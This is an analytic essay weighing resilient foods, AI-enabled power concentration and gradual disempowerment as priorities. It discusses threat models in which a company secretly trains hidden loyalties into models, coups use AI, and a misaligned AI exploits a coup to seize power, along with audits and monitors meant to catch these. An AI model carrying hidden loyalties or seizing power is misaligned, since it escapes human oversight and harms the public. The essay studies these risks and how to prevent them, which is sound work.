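The models' estimates of the damage from a war differ sixfold, but their estimates of the gain per dollar differ by a factor of only about 1.4. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Sandberg assumes that preparation stays useful for longer and costs less, which happens to offset his lower estimate of the damage.

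In both models, spending on resilient foods was more cost-effective than extra spending on AI safety. The next dollar spent on food was 400 times as cost-effective in the survey model and 100 times in Sandberg's. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the ratios were 6 and 4. The probability that food was the better use of money ranged from 84 to 99%, depending on the model and the amount already spent. But only eight of the 32 researchers contacted had answered the survey, and four of those eight were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which Denkenberger co-founded to work on resilient foods.

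The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, asked three people to evaluate *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One objected that the paper compares resilient foods only with AI safety and never with doing nothing. A weak case for food could therefore look strong if the case for AI safety were even weaker. The evaluator also criticised the lack of a discount rate and called the cost "prima facie absurd". In the evaluator's reading, $86 million would prevent about 40% of the harm from a nuclear war, assuming food distribution survived it.

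The paper's authors replied that food also did very well against an absolute standard, but conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low. In the survey model, the first $100 million spent on food is on average 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety, so this advantage disappears if the same preparation costs $2 billion.

The comparison with AI is also out of date. The paper assumed about 500 AI safety researchers by the time dangerous systems exist, and a chance of AI catastrophe averaging about 5%. The field now has a few thousand people, which lowers the value of adding one, but many researchers also put the risk higher, which raises it. Food preparation is also worth less if advanced AI arrives soon, because such AI could either destroy humanity or make today's preparations obsolete. If it arrives in five years, preparation has a quarter of its estimated value in the survey model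 and a fifteenth in Sandberg's.

### A second estimate

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) considered volcanoes as well as nuclear war and reached a different recommendation. Its *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter* identifies volcanic eruptions as the main source of risk and attributes most of the expected harm to mild or moderate cooling of 1 to 4°C. Governments could do a lot to limit that harm by keeping trade open, reducing waste and giving people the grain that now feeds animals. CEARCH therefore favours policy advocacy over more research into new foods. It estimates that a campaign costing about $1 million would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation, making it about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell.

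New foods would matter most if trade collapsed or the cooling was extreme, but CEARCH argues that those conditions would also make it hard to build the factories and supply chains these foods require. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this concern, finding that the food trade system withstands minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones.

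ALLFED replied that advocacy depends on research, because rushed policies could do harm. It added that new foods could supply about 19% of the world's calories even without international trade. These foods could also save millions of lives in a smaller crisis, since a 1% fall in food output raises prices by around 7%. CEARCH's author agreed that advocacy must be based on research, and said he was recommending only where the next dollar should go.

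The advocacy estimate is also uncertain. It depends heavily on experts' judgment that a two-person, five-year campaign would have a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country. Vasco Grilo, who reviewed CEARCH's analysis, thought that such experts tend to overrate their own field and that CEARCH had overestimated the deaths from mild cooling. The eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled farmland by about 1°C, and he estimated that it killed about 0.2% of Europe's population, while CEARCH's assumptions implied about 3%. His corrections reduced the campaign's estimated cost-effectiveness from about 33 times that of GiveWell's top charities to about 4 times.

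Nobody knows how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) found major uncertainties at each stage from the war to its environmental effects, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. When CEARCH assumed that a war would produce more soot, its 75th-percentile estimate of the cooling rose from 0.66°C to 3°C.

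The estimates for food differ widely, but even Grilo's sceptical figure suggests that preparing for a disaster can do more good than some excellent charities. Preparing for an AI disaster may not be as valuable. People already know how to grow mushrooms and seaweed and have records of past volcanic winters, but they have no comparable knowledge or records for most AI scenarios.

### Where preparation fails

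Preparation is often wasted. In the survey model, preparation is expected to stay useful for 20 years. With a 0.6% annual chance of full-scale nuclear war, the chance of one in that period is only about 11%. Preparation is less likely to be wasted if it helps in several scenarios. The same model gives a 3% annual chance of an event that reduces the world's food production by about a tenth, or a 46% chance of at least one in 20 years.

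Preparation can also make a bad outcome seem acceptable. Gorbachev said that studies predicting nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal, so a plan to feed survivors might weaken that motive. Denkenberger and colleagues used the history of arms reductions to estimate that this effect would cancel about 1% of the benefit. Their models assume average losses of 4% and 0.4%. CEARCH adds that rival nuclear states might see such plans as preparation for war. Dewar and colleagues compare this problem to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may provoke an attack that holding one's ground might have deterred.

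If a hedge makes people careless, the added risk can easily cancel out a small benefit. In the earlier comparison, the team saved 1% of the loss in a scenario with a 20% chance. If their work made people careless enough to raise that chance to just over 20.2%, the benefit would disappear. A hedge that saved 30% of the loss would still be worthwhile unless it raised the chance above about 29%. A developer with a detailed plan for containing a runaway AI system might release the system sooner, so the plan has to work well enough to make up for the extra risk.

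In some scenarios, such as a permanent AI takeover, nobody would be free to use the preparations. Power concentration may leave some people able to act, depending on how complete it is. Estimates of a hedge's value should therefore account for the chance that someone can still use it. If that chance is 50% in the example, the team's gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points, and hedging is no better than prevention. The same problem applies to new foods, though less severely, because people can scale them up only if enough industry and public order survive.

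### Which preparations must start early

Dewar and colleagues say the time to begin an action depends on how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners can foresee the failure, and how long the action takes. The action can wait if a signpost would give enough warning to complete it, or if people could carry it out quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise, planners should consider starting it now.

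The world has about six months of stored food. A war could begin with little warning, so any food source that would take longer than that to scale up must be partly ready beforehand. Telling political leaders which foods they could produce is much quicker, if researchers have already worked this out. Building up several years of food stocks takes too long to begin in an emergency, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished.

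Preparations that require institutions or trust are also slow. The experts CEARCH consulted stressed that policy advocates need several years of funding to build relationships with officials. Designing an oil-trading system normally takes years, and Shell began before the price collapse that made its system useful. The gap between Illinois's audit law and its first audits is more than a year, so a government that waited for an alarming test result before requiring AI audits could go that long without auditors.

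Some AI preparations are quicker. A company that has already built the controls can restrict a model's access to its internal systems at short notice. But RAND's test is hard to apply to a plan that relies on warnings. If the plan fails because clear evidence never appears, there may be no signpost, and people may have lost control by the time the failure is obvious. Any hedge against that failure has to be in place while safety tests still look reassuring.

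## Is extreme concentration of power too hard to stop?

Some people won't work on extreme power concentration because they think nobody could stop it, and others because they expect existing checks and balances to stop it anyway. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, has heard both objections. She said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, half joking, that the truth is therefore probably somewhere in the middle.

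That doesn't quite follow. In the hidden-difficulty model, someone who can't tell whether a scenario is hopeless or safe should expect far less from a year of work than someone who knows it is a toss-up. The value of the work depends on whether there is a time when the outcome is really open, which in turn depends on how a small group would come to power.

### How a small group could gain control

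Very large projects today need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Those people can strike, resign, refuse orders or talk to journalists. If AI could do their work, a small group could carry out such projects without them. The group could also turn money into labour much faster, because copying an AI system takes only computing power, while people take years to train and may not want the job.

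Hadshar describes several ways in which this could lead to unchecked political power, and she worries most about combinations of them.

In a power grab, people use AI to seize an existing institution. The head of an AI company might secretly train its systems to serve him personally. Since each generation of AI would help build the next, the hidden loyalty could spread to systems that governments and armies rely on. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him instead of the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, add that senior officials might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, then build up their power until they could stage a coup. They might not need a large force. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey. Small coups can succeed if the rest of the army thinks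 they already have, and AI could help plotters create that impression.

Economic forces could concentrate power without a coup. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. Hadshar compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of revenue in democratic Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats it as personal wealth. Norway's strong institutions may have protected it, or it may depend less on oil.

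A company or country might also outgrow the rest of the world. Hadshar thinks it would need to start with more than half of world output and give up the gains from trade. Even then, the process could be slow. An economy that began with half of world output and grew 30% a year, while everyone else grew 3%, would take about 20 years to reach 99%.

Hadshar uses the term "epistemic interference" for anything that damages people's ability to understand events and act together. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy or AI-run campaigns to persuade individual legislators. But people might also lose track of events because they moved too fast, or because people relied on AI advisers with a subtle bias towards the companies that built them. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about her work, Hadshar suggested that epistemic interference could reach a point of no return fairly early,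 since people who can't make sense of events will probably lose every other contest. She found surprisingly little research on the subject.

The result might not look like a dictatorship. In one of her examples, the United States still holds elections and nobody has lost the right to vote, but the parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most voters have no jobs and support whoever offers the best handouts. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and elections no longer settle anything important.

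### The case that nobody could stop it

Hadshar begins the intractability objection by saying that the forces driving extreme concentration of power may be very strong. If AI progress accelerated enormously and gave one developer exclusive access to overwhelmingly powerful systems, that developer would arguably decide what happened next. Most of those who stand to gain are also already powerful. They could oppose safeguards, hide their actions and stop others from organising. Some might be able to remove existing safeguards that became inconvenient.

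She replies that nobody yet knows how these forces will develop, so limiting them may be quite possible. This is a good reason not to put the chance of success at zero, but it doesn't show that the chance is high.

Her more substantial point is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so a very broad coalition could oppose it. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee joint action. Hadshar notes that elites are divided over AI safety even though an existential catastrophe would be bad for them too, and that a group made rich by AI might be able to buy off its potential opponents.

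She also argues that some promising safeguards already exist, though she doesn't know how much of the problem they would solve, even if people adopted all of them.

The objection is most convincing when applied to a developer who already has overwhelming AI, but much of the process of concentrating power happens before that point.

### Three stages

The scenario looks much less uniform when divided by how far the leading group has got.

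| Stage | What still limits the leading group | Main measures | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has a large lead | Rivals, ordinary politics and the need for human staff | Audits for secret loyalties, transparency rules, whistleblower protection, buying AI from several suppliers | AI companies, legislators, government purchasing officials |
| While power is contested | Institutions and workers that can still refuse | Shared access to the best AI, disclosures by insiders, court orders, strikes | Courts, legislators, rival companies, journalists, soldiers and other workers |
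| After one group has consolidated power | Little except its own members' choices | Almost none for outsiders | The ruling group |

Most of the measures available before anyone has a large lead are fairly ordinary. Auditors can test models for secret loyalties. The hidden objectives that researchers have so far trained into models as demonstrations were basic and easy to detect. Companies can tighten their security so that insiders can't tamper with training. Governments can buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that secret loyalties in one company's models don't affect all of those systems. Legislators can require companies to disclose what their most capable systems can do and how the companies use them.

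Some of this has begun. California already protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and Illinois's audits start in 2028, though they would help here only if the auditors looked for secret loyalties. Voluntary efforts are less reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and didn't make clear who had authority to decide.

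The same measures become harder to use once one company is far ahead. Its rivals and the government may have no AI capable enough to find a loyalty hidden in the company's models. An army that wanted to vet one of those models might have to rely on another from the same company. That is one reason to give legislators, courts and auditors early access to the best models. If only the president's staff have them, the people who are supposed to check the president will be slower and less well informed.

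During the contest, the outcome would depend heavily on whether people could still refuse to cooperate. Hadshar thinks workers might briefly gain bargaining power before they lose it, because AI may replace office work well before manual work and so push up manual wages. Workers could use that time to demand stronger institutions. Whistleblowers also matter most at this stage, but legislators have to protect them beforehand, because an employee is unlikely to report a plot to a body the plotters control.

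Once one group has consolidated power, resisting it may be close to hopeless. Workers without jobs can't strike, and human rebels would have little chance against an automated army. A ruler's death might change nothing if AI systems went on enforcing the ruler's wishes. If one regime controlled the whole world, no rival could defeat or outcompete it. Hadshar is generally sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, but she thinks even a decade or a century of such rule would be worth preventing.

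A low score for the last stage therefore says little about the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that some group gains a large lead, a 40% chance that a group with such a lead then moves towards unchecked power, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Early work that cut either of the first two numbers by a tenth would lower the total by one percentage point, even if nobody could do anything after consolidation.

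Very fast AI progress could shorten the contest to a few weeks, leaving nobody time to respond. The chance that nobody stops the group would then be close to 100%, and the total would rise to 20%. But the same early work would now reduce the total by two percentage points instead of one. In this example, prevention is more valuable when a leader would be harder to stop later, provided that prevention still works.

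There are two reasons to discount early work. Safeguards may not last, and if half of them disappear before the contest begins, the gain is halved. People may also protect the wrong institutions. Hadshar expects many power grabs to come at the end of a long, messy process, when some new organisation of people and AI systems may matter more than the bodies that today's anti-coup plans protect. This is partly why she favours work on people's ability to understand events, which would help on every route to concentrated power and against other AI risks. She adds that large amounts of AI labour may help with later problems, while only people can work on the early ones.

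These measures also leave out much of the world. Forethought estimates that Chinese dominance accounts for a growing share of the risk at later dates. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funding round that closed in July 2026, focused on democracies because influencing how authoritarian governments use AI "seems much less tractable". A seizure of power inside an authoritarian state may therefore be hard to influence, even at the earliest stage.

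### Rules that companies set for their own models

AI companies could also train their models to refuse to take part. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

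OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines for every deployment of its models, including a ban on their use in crimes against humanity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI doesn't want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". Users and outside developers can't override the *Model Spec*'s hard rules. But OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as a target and accepts that its models don't yet fully follow it.

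Such rules could restore some of the check on power that human staff provide. A would-be ruler who needs thousands of AI agents to falsify records or track opponents would struggle if they all refused. But the rules offer less protection against the company's own leaders, who could train another model without them. In a related criticism, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's constitutional language risks obscuring who has the power to shape AI behaviour and who is accountable for it.

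*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay whose author was not speaking for OpenAI or Harvard, goes further and calls reliance on a model's character "doomed to fail". A model working inside a classified facility may see only the documents it is given, so it can't tell whether its task is part of an illegitimate plot, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armed forces also want predictable systems, and the author expects them to demand versions that refuse less. In any case, the author doesn't want an AI system deciding to leak state secrets.

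The essay instead proposes using AI to watch officials. An AI monitor could read every document in an archive, and a government might let it see more than any human inspector because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. But someone would still have to choose the monitor and receive its reports, and if the president's office did both, the monitor would be no check on the president.

Requiring AI to follow the law has similar problems. Longview asks what a model should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later, or with a lawful order that would make later lawbreaking easier. A strict rule also wouldn't stop a group that could change the law.

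Company rules are more useful if outsiders can check that the model in use is the one the company described. Longview suggests several measures, including hashing, which produces a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights. Anyone with access to the deployed model could detect a secret replacement by comparing its fingerprint with one held by an independent registry. Auditors would still have to test the original model, because a matching fingerprint wouldn't prove that it was honest.

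### How the work could backfire

Published research could give would-be rulers ideas, so Hadshar advises researchers to keep public work fairly abstract and to consider who might learn from it. A non-technical writer is unlikely to teach the head of an AI company a new technical trick, but might give an idea to a head of state whose country has little AI expertise.

Warnings about power grabs can also provoke them, because people who think their rivals are about to seize power may try to do so first. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders "mitigating" the risk by installing their own allies at AI companies, or by speeding up the race with China. The commenter offered this as food for thought, without endorsing it. But such moves would be hard to prevent, since a politician who wanted control of an AI company could cite the same danger as an honest reformer.

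Hadshar tries to avoid making the subject partisan. She first wrote a profile of AI-enabled coups, then changed the topic partly because "coups" seemed likely to provoke a political fight. If people came to see audits as a left-wing or right-wing cause, the broad coalition she hopes for would be much harder to build.

A measure can also work as planned but only change who takes power. Audits and government oversight of AI companies both carry this risk. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly adds a way to disable its systems if a government tries to misuse them. An audit that removed every hidden loyalty would also remove this check.

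Whether such a measure is worthwhile depends on the total risk. Suppose companies and governments each have a 4% chance of seizing extreme power, and an oversight law halves the risk from companies.

| Government risk after the law | Company risk after the law | Total (8% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 6% | 2% | 8% |
| 7% | 2% | 9% |

The law is equally effective against companies in every row, but in the last row it does net harm. Someone who studied only companies would call the law a success even there.

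Some proposals would avoid giving the new power to any single body. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI companies share their best systems with several outside parties, and Hadshar would particularly like to strengthen legislators, judges and investigative journalists. For an international AI project, she and William MacAskill favour a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that ran the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several private companies, which would preserve some competition. A single national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, would remove most of that competition.

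Releasing the weights of powerful models would spread power more widely still, but it would also carry risks. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a dispute over this in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see much the same loss of control as a benefit, because no single company can decide who uses them. Critics of strict scrutiny, such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that it could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Both concerns can be right, so any policy on open models is likely to have side effects.

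### Would some concentration make the world safer?

Some people think some concentration of power would be worth having. A sole AI developer would have no competitors, and so less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one group had access to the most dangerous AI abilities, far fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon.

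Hadshar answers that people can manage those risks in other ways, including regulation, international agreements and better alignment techniques. She also distinguishes a world where power is already concentrated from the process of getting there. A monopoly might be calm once established, but competitors have more reason to gamble if everyone expects the winner to take everything.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* gives a more specific reason to doubt that human rule would protect against AI takeover. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI with a great deal of power, and can't easily ask other people to supervise it because most would oppose the coup. This would give a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity to take power itself.

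The argument for concentration is stronger when restrictions are limited. Keeping bioweapon instructions out of a public model doesn't give anyone control of a country. The July 2026 essay on how AI could go wrong suggests narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Many safeguards involve no trade-off. For example, an audit that finds a model's secret loyalty to a human might also find harmful goals of the model's own. Hadshar thinks the overall effect of power concentration on other AI risks is unclear, and she asks people working on power concentration to avoid making those risks worse.

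### A top priority that most people should leave alone

80,000 Hours puts extreme power concentration in its highest category of problems, but for now it asks most readers only to keep the risk in mind, especially if they work in AI companies, safety or governance.

The advice makes sense if the problem is important but few people are ready to help. Hadshar isn't yet confident enough in any intervention to direct many people towards it, and there are few jobs. A careless newcomer could also do more damage here than in most fields. Bearing the risk in mind requires much less commitment. For example, an official who is already writing a contract for military AI can ask whose orders the system will follow. If 3,000 people in AI safety each spent 1% of their time on such questions, they would add 30 person-years of work a year, close to what a few dozen full-time researchers provide.

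More money is now available for work on extreme concentration of power. In September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public funding round, worth $4 million, and some private funding. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 round covered twelve areas, from autonomous weapons to tax policy, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, initially for 6 to 18 months. Longview didn't announce a total, but as a rough guide, one typical grant in each area would cost between $1.2 million and $24 million a year. The round also paid for people to retrain, usually for about three months.

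The extra money has probably helped the field grow beyond the few dozen people it had in 2025, but Longview gave no headcount and still said that "not enough people work on it directly". Longview treats growing the field as one of the most useful things a funder can do, which goes further than Hadshar's advice. In the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving hoped ten times as many people would be usefully working on the problem by 2027, but expected the first 50 to have a rough time because so much of the work would be clarifying the problem.

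Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power concentration is so neglected that it could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still be "pretty competitive". The headcounts roughly support this. If 40 people work on power concentration and 3,000 on other AI risks, adding one person to each field grows the smaller one by 75 times as large a percentage. But this advantage would shrink as more people joined. If the problem were a hundredth as important and equally tractable, the best split under logarithmic returns would put about 30 people on it, fewer than it already has. Expanding the field tenfold would make sense only if the problem were much more important than that.

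### Weighing it by influence

A rough calculation can combine these considerations. It multiplies six illustrative numbers to compare an extra year of work on power concentration with an extra year of work on AI takeover.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, relative to AI takeover | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stakes, relative to AI takeover | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that early work can affect the outcome at all | 10% | 50% | 90% |
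| Tractability if it can, relative to AI takeover | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| People working on takeover for each person on power concentration | 10 | 30 | 75 |
| Share of the benefit left after side effects | −50% | 50% | 90% |

With 3,000 people working on takeover, the fifth row corresponds to 300, 100 or 40 people working on power concentration. In the last row, 50% means side effects cancel half of the work's benefit, and −50% means their harm is 1.5 times the benefit.

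The middle values give

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 × 0.5 = 0.75

so a year on power concentration is worth three quarters of a year on takeover. Changing one number at a time gives these results.

| Number changed | Result with the low value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Stakes | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that early work matters | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Tractability if it does | 0.19 | 1.9 |
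| People | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Side effects | −0.75 | 1.35 |

Any single high value makes power concentration the better choice, but several low values together can make work on it worth almost nothing by comparison. If the first five are all low and side effects stay in the middle, a year of work on power concentration is worth only 0.001 years of work on takeover. If all six are high, it is worth about 61 years. This range is too wide to treat 0.75 as an estimate of the true value.

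Doubt about whether anyone can influence the scenario has a limited effect, as with other problems of unknown difficulty. Someone who is 90% sure that even early work is hopeless still gets 0.15 if they use the middle values for the other inputs.

The assumption about side effects decides whether the work is worth doing at all, because it is the only number that can make the result negative. With the other assumptions at their middle values, work on power concentration beats work on takeover if side effects cancel less than a third of the benefit. So before asking how hard the whole problem is, a researcher should ask whether her project would lower the total chance that anyone gains unchecked power, or mainly change who gains it.

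The answer depends on the project. A lawyer who drafts rules requiring governments to buy AI from several suppliers might keep 90% of the benefit. An engineer whose audits also detected misaligned AI might achieve more than 100%, because her work would reduce the risk of AI takeover. But a researcher who published a detailed method for corrupting a military AI system could easily do net harm, even if the problem turned out to be very tractable.

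## Can anything be done about gradual disempowerment?

A power grab needs people who want power, and others can watch them, expose them or refuse to help. Gradual disempowerment may not involve anyone seeking power. People could lose influence because thousands of companies, government offices and voters each decide, for good reasons, to rely a little more on AI. The CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* introduced the idea to a wide audience in October 2026.

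### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also supply the labour and thinking that the systems can't do without.
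3. If AI supplies the labour and thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

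Most of the argument depends on step 2. A government that neglects its citizens today loses tax revenue, recruits and competent officials, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this protection because they have never lived without it. The oil-dependent governments in Hadshar's comparison are the closest example of what happens without it.

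Culture has had a similar protection. Ideas used to spread only through human minds, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. AI systems can write, read and pass on ideas themselves, which removes that limit.

A loss of human influence in one of the three systems can also weaken it in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend money lobbying for looser rules, which allow more automation. As fewer people do important work, voters may start to see human decisions as slow and risky, and support handing more of them to AI.

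How bad this gets depends on how strongly each loss causes the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every point of influence people lose in one system leads to g more points lost elsewhere. If g is below 1, an initial loss of one point grows to

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

| Further loss caused by each point lost (g) | Total loss from an initial loss of one point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points |
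| 0.8 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 10 points |
| 1 or more | Grows until no influence is left |

Lowering g from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total loss, so weakening the links between the systems could help a lot even if nobody can prevent the initial loss. But nobody has measured g, and one number may be too simple to describe the process.

### Why it looks so hard to influence

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks like gradual disempowerment as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind them. Because there is nobody in particular to stop, much of the work would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and supporting people who lose their incomes. Auditing models for secret loyalties might not help, since every model might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

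Competition also puts those who hold back from using AI at a disadvantage. According to 80,000 Hours, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI become more successful, which encourages their rivals to copy them. Piper (2026) reports in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to rely on AI systems for most of the work of building better AI, with people eventually only reading results and reports.

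Whether anything can be done about gradual disempowerment depends greatly on how much restraint slows growth. Suppose half of an industry keeps human approval for important decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other half drops it and grows faster.

| Yearly growth without human approval | Share left to the careful companies after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 6% | 45% |
| 8% | 36% |
| 15% | 14% |
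| 35% | 0.7% |

Companies that require human approval barely shrink if it reduces their growth by one percentage point. If it reduces growth by thirty points, they almost disappear, and only an industry-wide rule could preserve the practice.

There is also no agreed way to tell whether people are losing influence. An official who consults an AI system might be making better decisions or just signing whatever it suggests. Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to work out how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces people, where the tipping points are, and which interventions work. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military AI alone.

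Without a measure of people's influence, it is hard to know when to act. Suppose that influence falls by 10% a year and people can pass serious reforms only while they keep at least half of it, which gives them about six and a half years. If legislators need three years of data to be convinced and another four to pass a law and put it into effect, the law comes about half a year too late. If agreeing in advance on which warning signs count cut the three years to one, the law would come with about a year and a half to spare.

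These obstacles have discouraged even people who take the scenario seriously. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good proposed solutions and that all the known options seemed horrible. Garfinkel worried in 2020 that structural risks like this one might persist no matter how much research people did.

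### Would people let it happen?

Slow change gives people time to notice and respond. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, thinks this is a good reason to postpone much of the work on gradual disempowerment. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that by the time a coup or an AI takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt. In his view, gradual disempowerment would instead happen in public, and people would understand it much better once it began. They could use powerful AI to help stop it, and if everyone stood to lose everything, everyone would have a strong incentive to do so.

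Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, also doubts that people would stay passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise, form rival coalitions and sometimes reverse a trend. They may do so before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing, fear of losing control to AI might by itself cause a political upheaval.

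In the simple model above, resistance of this kind would lower g. But Jedlička offers his historical cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be. He also thinks serious social conflict is possible, so if he is right, a quiet slide into disempowerment is less likely, but a good outcome isn't much more likely.

Timing is a problem for both arguments. Here, as in a power grab, strikes and refused orders work only while someone still needs people's cooperation, so people may not fully understand the danger until they can do little about it. Davidson's advice to wait is safest for problems that leave people's bargaining power intact, such as AI-generated entertainment that turns out to be bad for them. It is riskier for changes in who pays taxes or staffs an army.

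Kulveit and a commenter drew opposite lessons from the history of kings. Kulveit pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has little say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. The commenter replied that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne, so later kings had good reason to give way. On that reading, the history looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. The commenter also suggested a subtler cause, which was that most of the best writers were commoners and sincerely persuaded some of the aristocrats who read them. The French court put up with Voltaire's hostility because no flatterer was as witty. AI might end that shortage of witty supporters, since people who favour human control could buy equally witty writing cheaply.

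### Assuming that someone else will solve it

Kulveit spent a year and a half discussing the argument with other researchers and described their reactions in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). People kept moving the hard part of the problem to another part of society. If he said that automation would reduce people's economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute the money. If he asked why a state that no longer needed its citizens would do so, they pointed to democratic values. If he said that AI might change those values too, they suggested an economic or political solution. Each answer was reasonable, but each relied on some system that still needed people.

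In his experience, specialists were especially prone to this. Others changed the subject to a more familiar AI risk, or to details such as whether machines would ever give better massages than humans. He also thought careers and funding drew people away from the problem. AI companies had built their plans around technical risks, and he guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously.

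Kulveit calls this a subjective account, and explaining why people avoid an argument doesn't show that the argument is right. The state might redistribute the money. But his observation suggests that anyone who relies on another system to solve the problem should be able to say what would keep that system responsive once it no longer needed human workers. A constitutional right to a share of AI revenue, with a court that can enforce it, at least begins to answer that question, while saying that politics will handle it does not.

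One technical researcher replied that he found the concerns hard to refute but had no idea what to do about them, whereas he had many ideas about alignment. He decided to keep working on alignment and suggested that others consider working on gradual disempowerment. That is probably the right decision for someone with his skills, but if everyone makes it, nobody will do the early work that later researchers could build on.

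### Would aligned advisers be enough?

One reason to set the scenario aside is that alignment would prevent it. If everyone had a capable AI adviser that told the truth and served their interests, the advisers would warn people in time and help them defend themselves.

Davidson argues that even if human wages disappear, some people will still own capital, which AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Consumers will still choose what to watch and read. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent assistants, and he finds it hard to see why they would keep doing things that would ruin them. He adds that letting a well-aligned AI make decisions could be an excellent outcome, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

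Kulveit mainly replied by asking whose interests the AI would serve. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, and officials could then end up approving decisions they no longer control. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Neither arrangement would give ordinary citizens an adviser inside the government.

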